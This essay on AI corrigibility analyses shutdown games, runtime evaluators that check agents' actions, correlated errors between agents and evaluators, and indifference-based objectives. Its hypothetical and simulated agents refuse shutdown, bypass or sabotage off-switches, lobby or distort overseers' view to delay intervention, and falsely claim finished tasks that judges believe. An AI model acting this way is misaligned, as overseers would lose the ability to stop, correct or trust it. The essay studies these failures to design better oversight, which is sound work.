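The off-switch game lasts for one decision, so it leaves out a common reason for an agent to stay on, which is that it could try a different action later. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the agent can take action A, worth −1 each time, or action B, worth +1 each time, but doesn't know these values. It proposes A in the first round, the person tells it to shut down, and it correctly infers that A is bad. In a one-round game it would lose nothing by shutting down, but here it can stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose B in the next. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that B is worth +1, and expects the person to reject B otherwise, staying on has an expected value of 9.9 over the remaining 99 rounds. The agent therefore refuses to shut down, even though it is uncertain, cooperative and right about the person's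 judgement of A.

The problem arises partly because the person has only two responses, so the agent can interpret "shut down" as "not this action". If she can also tell the agent to wait, a rational person who wants to see other proposals will do so. An order to shut down then means that no available action is worth taking, and an agent that trusts her judgement has no reason to disobey.

A block from a runtime evaluator normally applies only to the proposed action, so a cooperative agent is right to propose another. If the evaluator blocks an email because the manager has stopped the whole mailing, the agent needs a separate signal that the mailing has stopped. Otherwise it may reasonably assume that each block applies to only one email and go on to the next.

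Human error becomes more important when the agent proposes plans instead of single actions. If an action is again worth +1 or −5, and the person misjudges 10% of proposals, good or bad, an agent that accounts for her errors will act without asking once it is more than about 98% sure the action is good. If she misjudges 30% because the plans are long and complicated, the threshold falls to about 92%. Longer plans therefore give the agent more reason to act without asking her, even though a mistake in a long plan may be hard for either of them to see.

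Designers could have the agent ask about small steps that are easy to judge, but each question takes up someone's time. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would rarely do anything unwelcome, but most owners would soon stop using it. With the evaluator from the earlier example, a penalty of 0.05 per question means the agent stops asking once it is about 97.5% confident, rather than about 98.8%.

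An automatic evaluator helps here because each check takes few resources, so it can examine every small step and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. It remains unclear whether an agent counts as corrigible if it acts without asking when it is sure but always stops when told to. Such an agent bypasses the person, which the off-switch game treats as a failure, but it may be the assistant most people would want, provided its confidence is justified.

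### An agent that treats its goal as settled

The agents discussed so far have something to learn from being corrected, but *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that thinks it has nothing to learn. Clark calls an agent's goal settled if the agent doesn't expect human intervention to tell it anything useful about the goal or to catch a mistake in how it pursues it. The paper is a single-author preprint reviewed by panels of language models instead of academic referees.

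Such an agent has the same reason to avoid being stopped as the goal-maximisers described earlier. If an intervention would reduce the value it gets on average and nothing else changes, the agent does better when intervention is less likely, whatever its goal. Clark accepts that this conclusion is nearly true by definition under these conditions.

An agent can be certain of its goal and still value oversight because it expects to make mistakes. Suppose the office assistant is certain that it should finish the mailing but sometimes attaches the wrong contract. If the evaluator's blocks reduce the value it achieves by 4 units on average but prevent mistakes that would have reduced it by 5, the assistant is better off with the evaluator.

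Evaluators can therefore be useful to many agents that have no doubts about their goals. But this reason to accept an evaluator covers only help with the agent's existing goal. The assistant would achieve its goal even better with an evaluator that checked attachments but ignored the manager's stop orders. It also has less reason to accept the checks as it becomes more reliable, because it makes fewer mistakes.

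A benevolent goal does not fully remove the incentive to avoid intervention. An agent whose goal requires people to flourish can't achieve it by getting rid of them, but it might achieve more if nobody ever used their power to stop it. Clark distinguishes two ways this could happen. The agent may earn its overseers' trust, so that they see accurately what it does and choose not to intervene. Or it may distort what they see, so that they keep the formal power to intervene but never see a reason to use it. Unless the goal gives weight to people's informed control, it may not favour earning trust over distorting what they see.

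If manipulating people harms them, a goal of human welfare gives an agent some reason not to do it. Clark argues that the strength of this reason depends on how the goal adds up welfare. If the goal sums everyone's welfare and counts only the harm to the manipulated overseers, that harm is tiny beside the total. On Clark's rough assumption, there are 20,000 overseers in a population of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 people in a million. The reason is strong if the goal forbids manipulation outright or treats everyone's loss of control over the agent as a harm. The small number of overseers also matters less if the agent thinks they might usefully correct it, because it then loses something by misleading them.

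Clark gave eight language models the premises, without any scenario, to test whether they could reach the basic conclusion. Six derived the full argument in most of their runs, including the step that such an agent has a reason to reduce the probability or impact of intervention. This shows that current models can derive the argument, but not that any of them treats its own goal as settled.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that real agents fit the description. Clark conjectures that most do, because current training methods optimise behaviour against fixed measures and don't build in uncertainty about the objective. An agent may know that fallible people chose its goal and still lack the relevant uncertainty, since its goal need not be "whatever those people intended". But Clark concedes that the present evidence is against the conjecture. The argument also establishes the direction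 of the incentive but not its size, and an agent that people seldom have reason to stop gains very little by making intervention even rarer.

### Should an agent give up every conclusion its evaluator rejects?

An agent that values its evaluator may still have grounds to disagree with it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that one of its functions has a security flaw. A highly reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but does not identify an error. The part of the agent that judges its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while judging the belief unjustified.

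A designer could impose a veto, a rule that the agent must give up every conclusion its self-assessment rejects. The rule is reasonable when the agent can't tell correct warnings from incorrect ones. Suppose the evaluator issues 1,000 warnings and 900 are correct. If keeping a sound conclusion scores +1, keeping an unsound one scores −1 and giving one up scores 0, an agent that keeps all 1,000 conclusions scores −800, and one that gives them all up scores 0.

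Agolli replies that the process for deciding which conclusions to keep may use information that isn't available to the self-assessment. Suppose this process uses an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones, and the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. The self-assessment can't use the signal, but it has its own check. Agolli stipulates the following results for the 1,000 cases.

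| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions | Agent without the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 | Keeps |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 | Keeps |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 | Gives up |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 | Gives up |

Without the veto, the agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. With the veto, it keeps 38 sound and 1 unsound, for a score of 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the self-assessment is wrong 57 times. Those 101 cases are unusual because the agent's own signal favours the conclusion.

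Because of this selection effect, an evaluator's accuracy on a random sample of actions could be a poor guide to its accuracy when it overrules a capable agent. The error rates a and b in the earlier example would therefore have to come from the disputed cases. A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly flags this conclusion, and the agent should give it up. Training an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments always agree could make it reason better, but could also train the self-assessment to approve everything.

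It is unclear whether any current system has the kind of signal the example requires. Agolli cites an experiment in which a classifier that read a language model's internal states detected wrong answers better than the model's own judgement did, scoring 0.85 against 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. But the classifier tracked whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. The experiment also doesn't show that such a signal would guide the model after a credible warning.

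### From conclusions to actions

The veto lowers the agent's score in Agolli's example partly because the penalty for an unsound conclusion is no larger than the reward for a correct one. In the disputed cases, keeping every conclusion adds 57 to the score and subtracts 44 times the penalty. Once the penalty exceeds about 1.3, the agent scores higher with the veto. If the penalty is 5, as it was for a bad action in the earlier example, the agent scores −130 without the veto and 33 with it. So the example does not show that an agent may generally carry out an action the evaluator has blocked, especially one that could do serious harm.

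Agolli also separates keeping a conclusion from acting on it. Suppose the agent can have someone verify a conclusion before reporting it, with a penalty of 0.2, and that verification is always correct. The table compares three ways of handling the 101 disputed conclusions, one for each verdict a runtime evaluator can give.

| Verdict on the disputed cases | Score if an unsound report costs 1 | Score if an unsound report costs 5 |
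|---|---|---|
| Allow | 13 | −163 |
| Block | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 36.8 | 36.8 |

Asking a person to verify is the best option in both columns. It remains better than blocking as long as the penalty for each verification is below about 0.56, though a person who makes mistakes would reduce the advantage. The self-assessment approves 39 of the kept conclusions, and only one of those is unsound, so verifying them is not worthwhile when the penalty for an unsound report is 1. The self-assessment is therefore useful for choosing which conclusions to verify, even where it should not be used to decide whether they are sound.

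The agent in the security example can therefore keep believing that the flaw exists while it marks the finding as disputed and waits for a second opinion before publishing it. Agolli notes that a warning may have more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes. For the same reason, an agent can accept a block that it thinks is mistaken.

A stop order needs even more authority than a warning, because the office assistant should obey it whether or not the manager is right. If the assistant weighed her order by how often she is right when they disagree, it would stop only when it found her judgement good enough. A corrigible assistant can tell her it thinks the remaining clients should hear the news, but it still leaves the emails unsent.

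## How an evaluator inherits its designers' errors

An agent gains by deferring to an evaluator only if the evaluator is often right where the agent is wrong. But the same people usually build both, from the same documents and sometimes from the same language model. If they make a mistake that ends up in both, the evaluator will approve actions it should have blocked.

### The arithmetic of shared error

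Suppose the agent proposes a wrong action in 10% of cases, and the evaluator gives a wrong verdict in 10% of cases. If these failures are independent, they coincide in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If they are correlated, they coincide more often. Let p be the error rate of each component and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the components always fail together. Then

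P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so the whole system now carries out a wrong action in 5.5% of cases. The evaluator still errs in 10% of all cases, but it misses 55% of the agent's errors.

| Share of all cases | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action carried out | 1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong action blocked | 9% | 4.5% |
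| Right action blocked | 9% | 4.5% |
| All blocks | 18% | 9% |

The correlated pair interrupts its users half as often, so a developer who prefers combinations with fewer vetoes would choose it, even though it lets through more than five times as many wrong actions. To detect this problem, the developer has to measure how often the evaluator fails on the actions that this agent gets wrong, because the evaluator's overall error rate is 10% in both columns.

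### How one mistake reaches both components

The office mailing could go wrong in both components at once by any of these routes:

- A wrong idea of the goal. The developers believe that the company wants every client to hear about the new supplier as soon as possible. They train the agent to finish mailings quickly and write a standard that treats delay as harm. A CoastRunners controller that counted points would fail in the same way.
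- A wrong written standard. The developers know that only clients with active contracts should get the email, but they write "all clients on file". The agent's instructions and the evaluator's standard both contain that phrase.
- Shared training data. The agent and the evaluator use models from different companies, but both models learned from much the same text. If that text rarely treats a calendar invitation as a message, neither model may recognise an invitation as a way of contacting clients.
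- A shared base model. The agent and the evaluator are copies of one model, so a wording of the manager's stop order that confuses the agent will probably confuse the evaluator too.
- Intentions that have since changed. The deal with the new supplier has collapsed, but both components still work from instructions that were correct last month.

Using a different model for the evaluator helps avoid errors that come from sharing a base model with the agent, but it doesn't correct a badly written standard. A second team could catch the wrong phrase in the standard if it worked from the company's aims instead of copying the first team's document. Neither precaution helps when the developers' intentions change, because the agent and evaluator were both right when the developers built them.

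The agent and the evaluator can also pick up the same false fact while they work, for example by reading the same out-of-date client list. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They conclude that an independent judge could have caught many of the errors by reading this unused evidence. A language model annotated the runs, so the figures may reflect its own blind spots.

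### A sign error that defeats the off-switch

The off-switch game gives an uncertain agent a reason to let a person stop it if the agent's model of the person is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming mistake can remove that reason. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to serve a person's goal but has to learn it from what the person does.

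In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the person's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an action, from which the system infers θ. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The system then values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and does not allow for an error in the formula.

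A system with the faulty formula prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no recommendation can change its choice. The sign error and a θ of 1 occur together in 5% of cases (10% × 50%). Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so the average is negative whatever the person recommends.

A shutdown button does not help by itself. Suppose the person can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system chooses the risky action but before the action does any harm. The faulty system expects to gain 2 or 54 by continuing, so it ignores the order. One wrong character makes it disobey, even though it is trying to serve the person and is willing to learn about her preferences.

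The result changes if the programmers hard-code the system to shut down on command, because the shutdown code never uses the faulty formula and so is unaffected by the sign error. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system chooses the risky one. A working system yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This protection lasts only while the system has to pass through a state where the button works. If the faulty system can bypass that state, it will, because it expects the person to sometimes press the button by mistake. The 5% of disastrous cases then return, and the average becomes negative again. Rewarding the system for shutting down runs into the difficulties that Soares and colleagues found. Even when Carey sets the reward equal to what the system would have earned by continuing from that state, the system still avoids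 the button if a detour brings a small gain.

Carey doesn't discuss a separate evaluator, but the example can be extended to include one. If the evaluator scores actions with the same faulty formula, it will approve the risky action whenever the agent proposes it. Suppose instead that another team writes the evaluator's formula and independently has a 10% chance of making the sign error. The disaster now gets through in 0.5% of cases and lowers the average by only 0.25. If a blocked action is worth 0, the average can be as high as 1.2. The result improves because the evaluator's errors are now independent of the agent's, even though the evaluator is no more reliable than before.

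The numbers are deliberately extreme, and ordinary testing would probably catch a sign error this harmful. Carey argues that subtler mistakes, such as a wrong prior over the person's preferences, can cause the same failure. To rule them all out, designers would need a system that is uncertain about everything that might matter, which would require more computation than any computer can perform. They have to use approximations, and any of these may contain a mistake.

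### When the test contains the same mistake

Milli and colleagues designed a robot to catch such mistakes by testing its model of a person against that person's first orders, a method they call policy-mixing. Carey accepts that this method catches some faulty models but describes one it misses.

Suppose a person can order a better action or a worse one, but the system's software treats the two as a single action and always performs the worse one. The person keeps ordering the better action. The system records every order as the same action, finds that its model predicts her orders perfectly, and concludes that it no longer needs to follow them. It keeps performing the worse action indefinitely.

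The office assistant could have this fault if its software filed both "cancel the mailing" and "send the rest tomorrow" under "reschedule". If the manager canceled ten mailings, the log would show ten rescheduling orders, and the assistant's model would have a perfect record. An evaluator that read the log would also conclude that the assistant had followed every order. To detect the fault, it would have to read the manager's original messages or check whether the emails went out.

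Policy-mixing can detect a wrong model of the person's preferences, but not a mistake in the test's own categories. If those categories are wrong, a successful result is worse than no result, because it gives the system grounds to stop obeying.

### The case for one small module

A shutdown button is for occasions when other safeguards have failed, so Carey thinks it should not depend on those safeguards. Some part of the system has to work, but it need not be the reward function, the prior and the categories of action all at once. He recommends a shutdown module with code so simple that programmers can rigorously verify it. The rest of the system should meet three requirements, even if its designers have made serious mistakes elsewhere:

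1. The module can override the system's actions when it receives a shutdown command.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has a small incentive to keep the module.

A runtime evaluator can meet the first requirement by blocking every action after a stop order. Programmers can verify an evaluator that does only this far more easily than they can verify a language model. The other two requirements concern the system's own reasons, which the evaluator's code does not determine. Carey thinks designers could probably describe a system that meets all three, but he does not provide one.

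Verification can prove that the module stops the system whenever it receives a valid command, but not that the command will arrive. If the software that reads the manager's messages misclassifies her stop order as "reschedule", the module never receives it. Any stop order needs a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a physical switch.

### Separately written programs

Developers could try to avoid shared errors by having separate teams build the agent and the evaluator. Engineers hoped for the same benefit from N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a vote among the programs decides the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

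Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a carefully tested reference program.

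Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have coincided on about 127. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared them.

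Some of the shared faults were reasoning mistakes that anyone might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after another team used it. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

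Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered one small application. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume versions fail independently, not that it never works.

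Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programming agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. An ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle led to a smaller group of shared failures.

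Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. The worst program failed on more than 10,000 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419. A second component can therefore be worth having even if it shares some of the first one's errors, as long as nobody estimates the chance that both fail by multiplying their error rates.

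The lower a failure rate is, the more runs it takes to confirm. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that the most reliable programs fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion runs. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure.

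### Correlated errors among language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

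Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge estimated that a smaller model from its own family was right 71% of the time and a larger model from another company 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

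In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors when each judge chose the better of two replies. The table uses their results to estimate what would happen if an agent's and an evaluator's errors were equally correlated and each erred 10% of the time. "Open-weight" models are models whose parameters anyone can download. The ones tested here were much smaller and less accurate than the frontier models.

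| Judges compared | Correlation | Both components wrong | Agent's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model and an open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6% | 16% |
| Ten judges built from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 2.9% | 29% |
| Three frontier models from different companies | 0.56 | 6.0% | 60% |

The frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore realistic for two strong models that answer the same question. It may be too high for an agent and an evaluator, which usually have different tasks. Direct measurements of such pairs would be more useful.

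A weaker evaluator can share fewer errors with the agent, as the low correlation in the first row suggests, but it also blocks more correct replies. Suppose an agent chooses between two replies and is right 92% of the time. If a frontier evaluator is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the agent's, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases and the evaluator blocks a correct reply in about 3.2%. An open-weight evaluator that is right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, reduces the shared errors to about 3.6% but blocks a correct reply in 30% of cases, which few users would accept.

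Adding models to a vote also helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten open-weight judges provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

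An evaluator's accuracy also depends on how developers present the action to it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their own code. When a model saw its code in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance). The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. A copy of the agent can therefore be a useful evaluator if it starts in a fresh conversation, as in Herd's plan reviews, though it will still lack whatever the agent never learned.

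An agent's own account of its work can also mislead an evaluator. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed to have finished a task when the records showed they had not. Language-model judges relied on the agents' confident wording and so often believed these claims. With the same amount of human review, simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge. In customer-service tasks where only the agent could check the records, false claims made up 44–52% of failures. Where a simulated user could check independently, they made up only 3%.

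### Moving the alignment problem

A common objection is that an evaluator only moves the alignment problem to another component. Designers who can't give an agent the right goal have to give an evaluator the right standard, and they may get that wrong for the same reasons. Shared errors strengthen this objection, because they can make the evaluator miss problems in exactly the cases where people need it to catch them. There are three replies, and each works only under certain conditions.

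Judging an action may be easier than choosing one. Planning a mailing means deciding whom to tell, when and in what words, while checking one email against a stop order mainly means comparing a few facts. Khullar and colleagues obtained near-perfect ratings in fresh conversations, which suggests that a model can often recognise its own bad work. People can also get help with judging. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes giving human evaluators a language model's critique of a summary to read before they judge the summary.

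But judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. If judging a plan requires the same knowledge as making it, the evaluator has no advantage. It has one when it can consult something the agent can't alter, such as the mail server's record of sent messages.

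Another reply is that the evaluator can work with an incomplete account of what people want. To protect correction, it has to establish who may give a stop order, which task the order covers and which actions would continue that task. It can be right about all of this even if the developers were wrong about whether the mailing was a good idea. In Carey's example, the hard-coded shutdown raised the average result to 0.9 even though nobody corrected the formula.

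This is probably the strongest reply, because a narrow check gives designers fewer decisions to get wrong and does not rely on the agent's mistaken account of the goal. But it has clear limits. Carey's faulty system defeated the shutdown code by bypassing the button, and a check that covers every form of interference, including misleading reports, needs a much fuller standard. A narrow check also does not prevent harm that no authorised person has tried to stop.

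Finally, an uncertain evaluator can ask a person. Suppose the agent and evaluator share errors in 5.5% of cases, and the evaluator is uncertain in half of them. If it refers those to a person who always answers correctly, the share of wrong actions falls to 2.75%. The remaining errors are cases where the evaluator is confident but wrong. Carey's system was uncertain about θ but treated its formula as certain, so it would have asked the wrong question. The Bayesian bound has a similar weakness, since it holds only if the true hypothesis is among those the evaluator considers.

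Designers could have an evaluator ask a person when several models disagree, but this works poorly when the models share a misconception. Even 15 models would then agree, and the evaluator would not ask. It would be better to ask when different kinds of evidence conflict, such as when an agent reports that a mailing has stopped but a server log shows new emails.

The objection therefore holds for an evaluator that needs a full account of people's intentions and gets it from the same sources as the agent. It is much weaker against an evaluator with a narrower task and its own evidence. Such an evaluator still has to be correct, but its designers have a smaller problem to solve than the agent's designers did.

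### Who may change the standard

Even a narrow standard will sometimes be wrong, and someone has to be able to change it. The office manager needs to stop her mailing at once, but she doesn't need to be able to rewrite every department's rules. A company could let any manager stop a task in her own department and require two people to approve an edit to the standard. It would also need someone on call to make urgent edits, or the manager may wait days to restore her clients' contracts.

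Stricter rules can also be unsafe, so requiring approval only for looser ones isn't enough. For example, a new rule against changing archived contracts adds a restriction, but it also prevents the manager from correcting a mistake. Reviewers should check how an edit to the rules affects people's ability to stop, reverse and replace the agent's work, as well as how many actions it blocks.

The proposing agent should not be able to edit the standard, but it may influence the people who can. Suppose the evaluator blocks an email, and the agent sends the administrator a persuasive explanation of why the rule is wrong. If the administrator knows about the case only from the agent, the agent has in effect proposed its own exemption. The administrator should see the evaluator's log and the original messages before deciding. Two reviewers who read only the agent's explanation may make the same mistake,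 as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did without talking to each other.

A learned standard is harder to correct than a written rule. If the evaluator is a trained model, the developers have to retrain it on new examples, which may change its verdicts in unrelated cases. To catch these changes, they can run the old and new versions on the same recorded actions and have a person review every case where the verdicts differ. This also helps with written rules, where a small change in wording can have unintended effects.

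Tests of the old cases will not show that the company has a new plan, so designers can attach an expiry date to each instruction that depends on a plan. Once "tell every client about the new supplier" expires, the evaluator would ask a person before allowing more emails under it. Stop orders should not expire, or the agent could resume a mailing just because time had passed.

### When the evaluator blocks its own revision

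Suppose the standard forbids any action that weakens the evaluator, much as Claude Code's default rules stop it from changing its own permission settings. The developers then discover a mistake in the standard and ask the agent to install a corrected version. The evaluator classifies the update as tampering because it replaces the evaluator's rules, and blocks it.

Asking the evaluator to judge whether the revision is an improvement makes things worse, because it can judge only by its present standard. The larger the error in that standard, the more harmful the correction appears. If an evaluator uses Carey's faulty formula and θ is 1, it values the risky action at 54 and the safe one at 1. A revision that makes the system choose the safe action then looks like a loss of 53, when it is actually a gain of 51.

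Revisions should therefore reach the evaluator by a route it does not control. The developers could sign the new standard with a key that the agent can't use, and a small program could check the signature and install the file without the evaluator's approval. The evaluator would still block any attempt by the agent to change the rules.

Anyone who steals the key can replace the standard. To reduce this risk, the company could require signatures from two people, record every change, and delay edits that loosen the rules so that others have time to object. None of these safeguards should delay a stop order. If the developers are unsure whether an edit is genuine, they can halt the agent while they check.

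### Where the chain of checkers ends

Designers might add a second evaluator to check the first, then a third to check the second. If the agent and two evaluators each erred independently 10% of the time, all three would err together in 0.1% of cases, and each further evaluator like these would divide that figure by ten.

Shared errors limit this improvement. Suppose that about 5.26% of cases mislead every component, and that in the remaining cases each one errs independently 5% of the time. Each component then errs in 10% of cases, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example. The agent and one evaluator fail together in 5.5% of cases. A second evaluator reduces this to about 5.28%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5.26%.

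A checker that works differently can do more than several that work alike. The best candidate for the last checker in the chain is something like Carey's small module, which receives a stop order directly and halts the whole system, including the evaluators. It doesn't have to determine which evaluator is right, and programmers can inspect all of its code. People would still have to decide when to use it, and they make mistakes too and may rely on reports that the agent has distorted.

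Adding another checker can't remove that last dependence on people, but designers can make human mistakes easier to repair. If the manager stops the mailing for a bad reason, an authorised person can restart it, and the remaining clients get their emails late. But if an evaluator could overrule her stop order whenever it judged the reason to be bad, a mistake in its standard could leave nobody able to stop the mailing.

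## Objectives that make an agent accept shutdown

Carey's shutdown module protects people only if the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. A runtime evaluator can block some attempts to interfere with the module, but the agent may still have an incentive to try. Several researchers have therefore tried to design objectives that remove this incentive.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

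Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates an agent for whatever it loses when someone shuts it down. Carey and Everitt describe it for an agent that makes one decision, finds out whether a person has ordered it to stop, and then makes another. The agent has a normal reward N, which applies if nobody gives a stop order, and a shutdown reward S, which applies if somebody does. Along with S, it receives a payment f:

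f = E[N | no stop order] − E[S | stop order]

If q is the probability of a stop order, the agent expects

(1 − q) E[N | no stop order] + q (E[S | stop order] + f) = E[N | no stop order]

The probability q cancels out, so the agent gains nothing by making a stop order more or less likely.

Suppose finishing the mailing is worth 100 to the office assistant. If it is told to stop, its shutdown reward is 0 if it does so and −1,000 if any work continues. There is a 10% chance that the manager will stop the mailing. The assistant could prevent this by hiding its progress from her, but that would lower the value it gets by 5. Without the payment, it expects 90 if it is open with her and 95 if it hides. With the payment, it expects 100 if it is open and 95 if it hides, so it has no reason to hide.

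Unfortunately, the compensating reward also makes up for damage the assistant does to its own off-switch. Suppose the assistant can hand the mailing to a script that saves 1 unit of effort but ignores stop orders. If the manager orders a stop, the script keeps sending emails and the assistant's shutdown reward is −1,000, but the compensating reward rises to 101 + 1,000. The assistant still ends up with 101, which is more than the 100 it gets without the script, so it uses the script.

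Causal indifference, a variant that Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes this problem. The agent scores each action by adding two expected rewards, the normal reward if the manager lets it continue and the shutdown reward if she stops it, with fixed weights that don't depend on its influence over her decision. The script now scores 101 − 1,000 = −899, while working without it scores 100 + 0 = 100, so the assistant rejects the script. It still has no reason to tell the manager what she needs to know to decide well, because an honest progress report takes effort and raises neither reward.

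### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extends indifference to agents that act over many steps. Its "safety layer" is a correction that designers add to an agent's existing reward function.

In his example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity for political lobbying. It earns 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. The public gradually turns against petrol cars and, unless the agent lobbies, presses a button at the end of step 6. After that, the agent loses 2 for each petrol car it builds.

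Without the safety layer, the simulated agent obeyed the button but lobbied to delay the press. When one lobbying action could delay the press by two steps, the agent lobbied every second step from the sixth onwards, and the public never pressed the button.

Designers could remove this incentive to lobby by adjusting the rewards. When electric cars earned a reward of 2 each after the button press, the agent did not lobby. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Designers therefore have to set the reward exactly right from the start. If people set it only when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby over its value.

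The safety layer makes the agent calculate the adjustment itself. When the public presses the button, the agent receives a single payment:

payment = value of continuing under the old reward − value of continuing under the new reward

After step 6, 19 steps remain. Petrol cars would have earned 20 per step under the old reward, and electric cars earn 10 per step under the new one. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the correction is 19 × (20 − 10) = 190. This amount does not depend on what the agent does next, so switching to electric cars is still its best option. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power Holtman compares, even when one action could move the button press by five steps.

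Soares and colleagues found that agents of this general kind have no incentive to preserve their shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes this finding partly to their mathematical model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. In his model, the reward function is part of the world. When he gave the agent a chance to alter the new reward function before the button was pressed, it refused any change that would have kept it building petrol cars. Roughly, the compensating reward is calculated on the assumption that the agent will do as well as possible under the new reward function, so an agent that sabotaged that function would receive less reward overall.

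Holtman proves that his full design meets all five requirements from the 2015 paper, but only in environments without forces strong enough to defeat it. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it takes about 5,000 cars for the agent to accept. But a penalty that large might lead the agent to divert resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, and anyone who threatened to change the function could extort a small ransom.

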